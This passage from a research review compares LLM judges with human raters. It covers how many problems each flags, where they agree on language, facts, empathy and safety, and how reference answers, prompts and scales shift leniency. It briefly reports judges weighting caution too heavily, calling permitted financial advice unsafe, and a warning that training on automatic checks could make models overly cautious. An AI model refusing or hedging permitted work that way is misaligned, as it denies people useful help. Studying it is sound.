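| GPT-4o, all criteria at once | 100% | 100% | 2.1 | about 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all at once | 100% | 100% | 2.4 | about 22 |
| Llama 3 70B, all at once | 100% | 100% | 2.2 | about 20 |
| GPT-4o, separate requests | 100% | 100% | 6.1 | about 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, separate requests | 100% | 100% | 8.2 | about 74 |
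| Llama 3 70B, separate requests | 100% | 100% | 6.4 | about 58 |

The human assessors named a similar number of problems overall. B seldom commented but named several problems at a time, while C always commented but often named none. The LLMs named about twice as many problems as people did when given all nine questions in one request, and roughly five to seven times as many when given each question in a separate request.

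Some of that increase may be repetition, because a model answering separate requests can't see which problems it has already mentioned. But repetition probably isn't the main reason, because the models still named 5.0 to 6.6 problems per comment when they answered one question at a time in a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers. Their scores stayed fairly close however the questions were asked. The number of problems a judge lists therefore depends heavily on how it is asked, and a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a stricter judge.

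It is less clear how many of these problems were real. Wang, Makarova and colleagues checked only the comments that proposed a concrete correction, and they used an LLM to do it. The LLM usually accepted more than 90% of the corrections as relevant and correct, both for those written by people and for those written by LLMs. To validate this check, they paired human corrections with the wrong essays, and the LLM rejected most of them. That is an easy test, and it doesn't show that the LLM would reject a plausible correction to a sentence that was already fine.

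### Survey questions, where LLMs found fewer problems

Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found in *Survey question evaluation at scale* that GPT-4 flagged fewer problems than people did. The study used a standard checklist with 27 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a survey question is vague or asks two things at once. GPT-4 applied it to 118 draft questions by master's students and flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question. The students, evaluating their own questions, flagged 6.3, and an expert with more than 20 years' experience flagged 12.1.

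GPT-4 flagged 22% of the problems that the expert flagged, while the students flagged 37%. The expert did not flag 25% of the problems GPT-4 flagged or 31% of those the students flagged. If the expert were always right, GPT-4 would have slightly higher precision than the students (0.75 versus 0.69) but much lower recall (0.22 versus 0.37).

Roberts and colleagues warn that the expert's long lists could include many false alarms, and that this checklist may encourage them. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts flagged averages of 7.3, 10.6 and 11.3 problems. All three flagged more than the two LLMs did, and more than the novices (the students and a research assistant with no training in questionnaire design), who averaged about 6.5.

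The result depends partly on the model. On those 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6.1 problems on average, close to the novices, and GPT-4 flagged 4.3. Among problems likely to bias people's answers, such as sensitive wording, Claude flagged 62% of those the main expert had flagged, compared with 21% for GPT-4. Claude also flagged more problems that the expert had not flagged than GPT-4 did.

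The checklist may matter too, because a model can answer "no" to each of its 27 questions, whereas a request for comments invites a list of faults. But a checklist alone doesn't make an LLM flag less than an expert. An earlier study by Metheney and Yehle, which Roberts and colleagues cite, used a shortened version of the same checklist and found the usual pattern. GPT models flagged problems that a human expert hadn't in about 15% of cases, and the expert flagged problems that the models hadn't in about 5%.

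### A usability test on video

MeasuringU, a firm that researches how people use websites and apps, ran a small test with a six-minute video of a participant trying to reserve a table at a sushi restaurant through a booking website. Four of the firm's researchers listed the problems they saw. ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which each processed the video four times, also listed problems.

The researchers found nine problems between them. ChatGPT found five of these over its four runs, and Gemini found four. One of ChatGPT's runs found none of the nine. Together, the models also listed 11 problems that no researcher had mentioned.

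MeasuringU later checked the 11 additional problems. *AI Found One Real Bug* (Scott) reports that one was real, seven were false alarms and three described events that never happened. In the real one, Gemini reported that the participant had used the browser's search to look for "sushi" on the page, which suggested that the website's filters had failed. Gemini also claimed that the participant had chosen the highest price range, but she had chosen a middle one.

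These figures are enough to calculate precision and recall, if the ten confirmed problems are all there were:

| List | Problems listed | Real | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers together | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT, four runs | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gemini, four runs | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Both models together | 17 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The four researchers had perfect precision partly because one of them, the senior researcher, also decided which problems were real. Pooling four runs also made the models' lists longer. Even so, the two models together listed almost twice as many problems as the researchers and found fewer real ones.

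### Why people flag fewer problems

People have limited time and get tired. McAleese and colleagues thought contractors had caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, then because of gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then because of the difficulty of the bugs. In the last two cases, the contractor doesn't see the problem, so a short list isn't always a sign of tolerance. The experts in the survey study flagged the most problems, which also suggests that knowledge makes lists longer.

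People also notice small faults and decide not to mention them, but they differ in which faults they consider too small to mention. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), when two people marked the errors in the same translations, their marks overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51. They agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, and in long, nearly perfect translations they often disagreed about whether a small flaw was an error at all. The overlap between LLMs and people was only somewhat lower, at 0.39 to 0.44. An LLM judge's precision on minor faults therefore depends on which person's marks are used as the standard.

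### When a longer list helps

Whether extra flags are worth having depends on what it costs to check them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer, which they designed to put precision ahead of recall because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value on this measure:

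value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being correct, takes 10 minutes to check, and wastes another 5 minutes if it is wrong. If it concerns a bug that would take an hour to fix later, its expected value is 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes. If it concerns a blemish that would take 5 minutes to fix, its expected value is 2.5 − 10 − 2.5 = −10 minutes. Only the first comment is worth checking, even though precision is the same in both cases.

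Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure only roughly measures precision, because a developer may accept a needless change or ignore a correct comment. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use to train models to write code, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy these checks could become overly cautious.

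False flags can also do harm when a model acts on them without human review. Lan and colleagues had models revise their answers to math and coding problems. On average, 14.4% of the revised answers were correct without feedback and 13.0% with the models' own critiques. The figure rose to 43.7% with human-annotated critiques, although those drew on the right answers. On other tasks, such as chat and summarization, the models' own critiques helped slightly.

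Human review can remove many of the bad flags. In *Standardizing the Evaluation of Usability Test Results*, experts gave the highest quality ratings to usability findings that an AI produced and a person then reviewed. But review takes time. In MeasuringU's test, someone had to check 11 additional claims against the video to find one real problem.

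## Which kinds of problem do LLM judges and people agree on?

LLM judges and people agree fairly well about qualities visible in the text, such as fluency, length and the amount of practical guidance in a reply. They agree less about legal or logical soundness, empathy, and whether a reply does what the user wanted. Agreement about safety depends on what counts as unsafe. Most of the evidence is scores and preferences rather than comments.

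### Noticing a property and weighing it

An LLM judge and a person can prefer different replies because only one of them caught something, such as a wrong date, or because both caught it but gave it different weight.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate these reasons. They had 21 LLM judges choose the better response in about 50,000 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate requests, each judge also said which response had more of each of 87 properties, such as detail, warmth and factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they still gave the same answer about a property 85.9% of the time. (This figure leaves out two small models that usually picked whichever response came second.)

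That percentage overstates the agreement because it covers only properties on which each judge gave the same answer after the two responses swapped places, about 22% of the comparisons. Without this filter, agreement was 69.5%.

Seven people answered the same kinds of question about 23 of the pairs, covering two or three properties for each pair. The majority of people and the majority of LLM judges gave the same answer in 54 of 55 property comparisons, and in the other one the people were tied. The two majorities agreed on which response was better in only 13 of the 22 pairs where people had a majority.

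In one pair, the user asks how to care for yourself after a tooth extraction. One response recommends flossing and keeping the mouth from getting too dry. The other only suggests seeing a health professional. Six of the seven people and 19 of the 21 judges found the second response more cautious, and nearly everyone found the first more specific. But people preferred the first response by 4 to 2, while the judges preferred the second by 13 to 8. The judges apparently gave caution more weight than the people did.

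These 23 pairs can't show how often people and judges disagree in general, because Cao and colleagues chose 21 of them because the judges disagreed with each other. Several of the judges' majorities were only 11 to 10, so one switched vote would have reversed each of them.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave to each property:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

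Each d is +1 if response A has more of a property, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that property, and b is a constant. Suppose b is 0, A is more specific and B is more cautious. A person who weights specificity at 1.2 and caution at 0.8 has s = 0.4 and chooses A about 60% of the time. A judge with the same d values but the two weights reversed has s = −0.4 and chooses A about 40% of the time.

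The estimated weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's answers about the properties but learned new weights from the datasets' labels, which came from people in nine of the 17 datasets. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, so different weights explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remained.

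Some of the rest may come from properties that are hard to judge. When LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful in 91.5% of the comparisons that passed the filter, but on which was more factually accurate in only 64.2%. These figures compare judges with one another, not with people. Many of the properties that people rated were easy to see, such as directness and humor, so the near-perfect match between people and judges may not extend to properties that take knowledge to check.

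### Language and format

LLM judges and people agree closely on simple features of a text. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a panel of people labeled 100 machine-generated texts. They agreed on sentiment in 99% of cases, on topic in 97% and on formality in 89%. However, Claude's formality labels matched the panel's on only 55% of informal texts, compared with 99% of formal ones.

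Claude matched the panel on fluency, rated on a five-point scale, in 73% of cases. Panel members agreed with one another in 66%, so a judge could hardly have done much better. Most of the disagreement was about texts of medium fluency.

*DiscoX* (2025) reports high agreement on translations. Linguists reviewed five judge models' verdicts on 50 translations and accepted 95.2% of those on fluency and 96.4% of those on appropriateness. However, the linguists were checking verdicts instead of grading the translations from scratch, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently.

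Neither study used assistants' replies. Agreement on language problems also depends on who wrote the text and the language it is in. LLM judges were much stricter than trained raters about learners' grammar, but more lenient than native speakers about replies in Indian languages.

### Facts, omissions and reasoning

The contrast between language and content is sharpest in a study of a Polish legal exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models take the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a practice case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o graded the three judgments by the same criteria, and GPT-4o's prompt included the correct legal analysis. Each cell in the table shows the committee's score followed by GPT-4o's.

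| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

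The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed by the committee's scores and passed easily by GPT-4o's. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, irrelevant case law and contradictory reasoning. It also found that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. According to Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o's comments largely overlooked these faults and focused on surface features.

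The similar scores for style are weak evidence of agreement. GPT-4o gave all three judgments 8 points, which happened to be close to the committee's scores for two of them. The committee gave Bielik's judgment only 3, because it used no legal terminology and was too terse to understand.

Fluent writing can mislead people as well. At first glance, the judgments seemed legally valid to the committee members too, and they found the errors on closer reading. The exact gaps mean little because the comparison covers only three judgments and one LLM judge, now an old model, but a difference of 28 points out of 30 on all three is hard to attribute to chance.

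LLM judges do notice errors of fact and logic when nothing else distracts from them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 model to difficult prompts, such as programming and math problems. Gemini 3 Flash made a small change of each of these types:

- Reversed cause and effect: inflation that forced a central bank to raise interest rates becomes a rate rise that forced up inflation.
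- A crucial omission: a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user.
- A swapped entity: instructions for handling a table of data name the wrong programming library.
- Reversed logic: an installation that should proceed only for administrators proceeds only for everyone else.

Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers to the difficult prompts and confirmed that the change had made 92% of them wrong. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared original answers with altered ones. It preferred the original in 96.6% of cases with reversed cause and effect, 98.7% with an omission, 99.4% with a swapped entity and 99.2% with reversed logic.

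This comparison is unusually easy because the two answers differ only in the error. An omission is especially obvious beside a version that includes the missing detail. The judges that overlooked missing information in the health chatbots' replies had no better version to compare each reply with. Having something to compare with may also be why GPT-5.4 agreed with people more on whether the university chatbot's answers were grounded than on whether they were correct. But a reference isn't always enough, since GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and still missed the errors in the exam.

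### What the user wanted

Two ordinary replies differ in many ways at once, and the difference that matters to the user may be small. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether users' complaints help a model revise its answers, and whether an LLM judge recognizes the improvement.

For the planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash wrote short user-style complaints, such as that cause and effect were reversed. The researchers also collected 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. One model found messages in which the user repeated a request, pointed out a mistake or doubted the answer. Another removed complaints that reflected personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. A human annotator agreed with 86% of these decisions in a sample.

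Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3 8B each revised the faulty answers twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem, with the complaint in its prompt. In a separate request without the complaint, it chose the better of the two revisions.

The table shows how often each revision fixed the problem. The last two columns cover only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't.

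| Errors | Revised by | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Cases where only the first fixed it | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 53% | 26% | 274 | 54.0% |

In the real conversations that Gemini 3 Flash revised, the judge preferred the unfixed answer in 62.8% of cases and declared a tie in 3.3%. A judge that gave the most weight to whether the problem was fixed would have preferred the fixed answer almost every time.

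Part of the explanation is that the judge didn't notice the problem. Errors that remained after a revision made without the complaint were often hard to find. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without the complaint, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed the complaint. A judge is therefore more likely to miss errors that it couldn't fix without help.

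The judge may also have given too much weight to style. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to tone, length and formatting, and fewer to content, than revisions made with one. The researchers then revised the unfixed answers a second time, again with or without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the revision with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred the fixed answer just 34.2% of the time. It may have favored style, or it may have missed the error that remained in the other answer.

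The results from real conversations are weaker evidence than those from planted errors. Human annotators checked samples of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem. Their agreement with Gemini (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, so Gemini may have misclassified many real cases.

The 34.0% figure is especially doubtful because the judge preferred the revision made with the complaint almost as often, in 32.5% of cases, across all the real conversations that Gemini 3 Flash revised. That could mean that the judge's preference didn't depend on whether the problem was fixed, or that the labels were a poor indicator of whether it was. For Qwen's revisions, the figure rose from 35.0% in all cases to 54.0% in the selected ones, so those labels must contain some information.

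The study also has no human preferences to compare with the judge's. In a small trial, annotators found it very hard to choose between the revisions, because the answers were long and required expertise in many subjects. People who hadn't seen the complaint might have missed the problem too. The complaints were presumably so useful because the users who made them knew what to look for.

Judges and people can also interpret a request differently. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), human annotators and an LLM judge agreed less on instruction following than on fluency. In 176 cases, the annotators rated the connection between the instruction and the text as weak, while the judge rated it as strong. One instruction was to explain a belief, and the text explained what a belief is. The annotators said this did not follow the instruction, but the judge accepted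 it because it was on topic. In Han and colleagues' study of interview interpretations, Claude also rated sentences generously when they had the right topic and little else.

### Empathy and tone

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of experts and LLM judges on emotional support. It covers 1,000 messages from people seeking mental-health support, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings for each judge.

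Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, then calculated an intraclass correlation to measure how consistently a judge and the experts separate better sources from worse ones. A value of 1 means their averages differ by at most a constant offset. The table lists the lowest and highest correlations among the four judges, and the last column shows how much the experts' averages varied among the nine language models.

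| Attribute | Consistency with experts | Offset | Experts' lowest and highest averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 and 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 and 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 and 4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 and 4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 and 4.89 |
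| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 and 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 and 4.96 |

The judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness, which concern practical suggestions a reader can point to. They inflated empathy the most, by 15% to 20% of the scale, but ranked the sources in much the same order as the experts did. That ranking is uncertain because it rests on only nine averages per judge. For GPT-4o's empathy scores, the 95% confidence interval for consistency is 0.33 to 0.89.

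A judge can agree closely with experts on averages and still be unreliable on a single reply. The study also lists mean squared errors, which appear to be for individual replies. After subtracting the squared offset, the typical error on guidance is about 0.9 to 1.1 points for every judge. These judges could help a developer choose between nine models, but they are too imprecise to show whether a particular reply gave good guidance. Some of this error probably comes from the experts, since the reported total of 80 to 170 hours, at 5 to 10 minutes per conversation, is only enough for one expert to review each conversation.

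In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They used 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, crowd workers and LLMs answered 21 questions about how empathetic the support was. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other (median weighted kappa of 0.60 and 0.58, respectively), and it was more reliable than the crowd workers.

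This comparison favors Gemini slightly, because the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. A judge can also have a good kappa and still rate consistently higher or lower than people do, so the study doesn't contradict the inflated empathy scores in the mental-health benchmark.

Agreement varied greatly by question. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave advice (0.69 to 0.77) or asked about the other person's experience (0.69 to 0.76). They agreed much less on whether a response communicated understanding (0.29 and 0.43 on two versions of the question). Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with one another (correlation of 0.67). An empathy score is therefore more trustworthy when it measures specific behavior. Similarly, the experts in the AI counseling study complained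 about superficial reflection of feelings, which is harder to identify than whether the counselor reflected them at all.

Some LLM judges give such high scores for tone that their agreement with people is hard to measure. In *EmplifAI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a GPT model's Japanese medical dialogues average scores of 4.97 to 5 on all seven criteria, including empathy and fluency. Gemini's scores correlated moderately or strongly with crowd workers' scores for most of the other models, but not for the GPT model, whose scores from Gemini barely varied.

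### Safety

In the mental-health benchmark, safety had the smallest range of offsets and the lowest consistency, and both results partly reflect how safe the replies were. The experts' average safety score was about 4.7 out of 5, so no judge could have been more than about 0.3 points too generous. The nine models' averages also differed by only half a point, which left little for a judge to detect. This explanation works less well for relevance. The experts' scores varied about as much on relevance as on understanding, yet all four judges were more consistent with the experts on understanding, and the gap was wide for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

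LLM judges seem more consistent on obvious harm than on risky advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six LLM judges rate replies in English and translated into five other languages. On violence and similar topics, four judges' safety verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.75 across languages. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, no judge with a measurable value exceeded 0.58. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more permissive. All the judges could identify the replies as advice, so they disagreed about whether a language model should give it.

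The study didn't compare the judges with people. But if a judge's verdict changes when someone translates the reply, the judge can't agree in both languages with a person whose verdict stays the same.

Human raters may not have a shared standard for safety either. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tests whether models can refuse harmful requests in a psychologically informed way. Two annotators rated 50 replies on four criteria. They agreed closely on two (kappa 0.85 and 0.89) but much less on the other two (0.20 and 0.29). On the second two, the LLM judge gave higher scores than both annotators, by up to 0.94 points. The researchers suggest that the annotators compared the replies with psychological theory in general, while the judge scored them against what a model could reasonably say in reply to a short question. They leave open which standard is better.

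### Agreement by type of problem

The ratings in this table are rough, because the studies used different measures and materials.

| Type of problem | Agreement between judges and people | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language and format | Strong on clear cases, weaker on middling fluency and learners' writing | Moderate: several small studies, few on assistants' replies |
| Factual error | Strong when two answers differ only in the error, poor in the legal exam | Moderate for planted errors, weak for legal errors (three papers) |
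| Missing information | Strong beside a complete answer, weaker when the judge sees one reply | Moderate: planted omissions and ratings of health chatbots |
| Reasoning | Strong on isolated reversals of logic, poor on long legal arguments | Weak for long arguments: one judge and three papers |
| Empathy and tone | Fairly good on order and specific behavior, but scores are too high | Moderate: many expert ratings, but only nine averages per judge |
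| Safety | Unclear: judges are steadier on overt harm than on regulated advice | Weak: little variation in expert scores, and some studies compare only judges |
| What the user wanted | Apparently weak when the user's complaint concerns a small part of a long answer | Weak to moderate: good labels for planted errors, poor ones for real complaints, no human preferences |

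## What makes an LLM judge lenient or strict?

When an LLM judge and a human rater give a reply different scores, they usually differ in several ways at once, such as what they have read, how they understand the rubric and whether one of them wrote the reply. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep everything else the same. They have tested reference answers, the wording of the prompt, the rating scale and, in one study, the length of the reply this way. Nearly all of these experiments measure scores or verdicts rather than comments. The evidence that judges learn leniency from human writing, or are lenient because of their role, is mostly indirect.

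### Reference answers

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself. When it can't, it can still check whether a reply reads well and sounds plausible, and most replies from recent assistants do. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated replies without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to how strong most replies seem in isolation.

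Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested the effect of the reference directly. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as how many papers meet a condition, and calculated the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. No people rated these answers, so the study compares the judges with the calculated right answers.

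| Judge | Reference in the prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

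Without the reference, the share of answers marked correct rose by 3 points for Claude, 23 for Qwen3 14B and 30 for Qwen3 8B. The judges and the answers stayed the same, which is good evidence that the missing reference caused the increase. Giving Claude passages from the literature instead of the reference barely helped, because a judge can't use eight passages to confirm a figure that depends on hundreds of papers.

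Claude's small offset is misleading. It rejected almost a third of the right answers, but there were few right answers to reject. If a is the true share of right answers, the share that Claude marks correct is:

share marked correct = a × (1 − 0.307) + (1 − a) × 0.111

With a = 0.204, this gives the 23.0% in the table. If half the answers had been right, the same error rates would give 40%, and Claude would look 10 points too strict. But the error rates also depend on the answers. One of the six systems could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time, but Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers and marked 66.4% of all its answers correct. A missing reference makes a judge less accurate, but whether it makes the judge lenient or strict depends on the judge and on what it is judging.

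Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found them lenient, tending to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to human annotators. That maximum doesn't show how much a typical score changes.

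*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges misgrade responses because they don't know the answer. Analysts with finance degrees labeled 1,200 responses to business, math and reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts (kappa), including separate figures for questions GPT-4o itself had answered correctly and incorrectly.

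| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The human-written reference helped most on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, where GPT-4o's own answer hardly helped. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human-written references, higher than GPT-4o with its own. These figures may slightly overstate how much the references help, because the analysts worked from the same human-written answers, and a judge given those answers will agree with the analysts more, even where the answers are debatable.

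When Krumdick and colleagues edited the references to make them wrong, the judges became too strict, accepting few wrong responses but rejecting many right ones. References can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote the 40 math and reasoning references in MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge that relied on it would mark a correct answer wrong. Judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the judge model learned in training.

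Even with a correct reference, a judge can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given official answers to legal questions accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while people accepted 72.0%. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge disagreed with the researchers' labels 14 times, 13 of them by rejecting a correct answer. Neither comparison included the same judge without a reference, so neither shows that the reference made the judge stricter.

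References cause more problems when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing them the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that gain. The judges apparently treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a reference similarly helped a decision model called Kev-4B only when a question had a single correct answer. On a test of following precise instructions, the model's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

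### A harsher prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make a judge stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Michael Overton of the University of Idaho had gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rate explanations that four models had written for a sample of 400 texts. The judge scored them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The first prompt asked for "very critical" evaluations, but most of the scores were high. Overton then added three lines. The first told the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", and the other two repeated the point before and after the evaluation.

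Average scores across the nine criteria fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The prompt caused this drop, but it was small, at about 4% to 6% of the scale. It also varied by criterion. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for three of the four models and fell to 4.99 for the other. Coherence fell by 0.39 to 0.53 points for three models, and by 1.23 for the explanations that gpt-oss had written itself.

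Overton prefers the harsher prompt because it spread the scores out more. But nobody scored the explanations by hand, so it is unclear whether the lower scores are more accurate. The judge had to write a rationale before each score. Those rationales could have been used to check whether the harsher prompt led the judge to name more real faults, but Overton compares only the scores.

More detailed instructions don't reliably bring an LLM judge's ratings closer to human ratings. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested open-weight judges on German clinical texts. When the prompt included detailed rules for each criterion, most judges agreed less with the medical experts.

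### The rating scale

The numbers on a scale could affect a judge's scores if the judge has learned to use some of them more than others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with a form of intraclass correlation that, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other.

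| Scale | Agreement between people and judges | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, but the average gap there was only about one percentage point smaller than on the worst scale. The students changed scales along with the judges, so part of the difference may come from how the students used the numbers. The study doesn't report whether either group's scores went up or down, so it shows that the scale affects agreement, but not that any scale makes judges lenient.

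The result may not apply to ratings of assistants. The 150 items came from six benchmarks, and most of them concerned other tasks, such as comparing the meaning of two sentences or rating toxicity. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570, compared with 0.517 on the 0–5 scale). With so few items, that difference could also be due to chance.

### Habits learned from people

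Managers rarely give employees the lowest ratings, and public writing about people's work tends to be polite, so a language model trained on such text might also rate leniently. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) propose this explanation in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, after three studies of GPT-5-mini as a rater. The model rated people's performance rather than assistants' replies, and it returned only scores, not written feedback.

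Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a five-level scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". About 60% got the middle level, "Meets Expectations", and almost nobody got the lowest two. Ratings inside real companies show a similar pattern. Rilke and Sliwka then defined each level as a fifth of the executives, so that 20% should have received each score. The model put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next one up.

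In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them. When it rated them one at a time, it mostly gave the weakest applications a 2 or 3 instead of a 1. When it rated five together and had to sort them into fifths, it used each score about equally often. Rating five at once made the judge stricter with the applications, whose average score fell, but more lenient with the executives, whose average score rose.

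The third study used an existing experiment in which workers typed out text from distorted images. Raters saw a worker's result on one page out of ten, along with the average for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall percentage. Human raters rated workers about 10 points higher when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini showed no leniency, and telling it about the bonus made no difference.

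Without the bonus, neither the human raters nor the model was lenient. For a worker who got an average 42.5% on the visible page, Rilke and Sliwka's regression predicts a rating of about 42.6 from people and 42.5 from the model. So the leniency in this experiment came from people's concern for the worker's pay, and there is no sign that the model reproduced that leniency.

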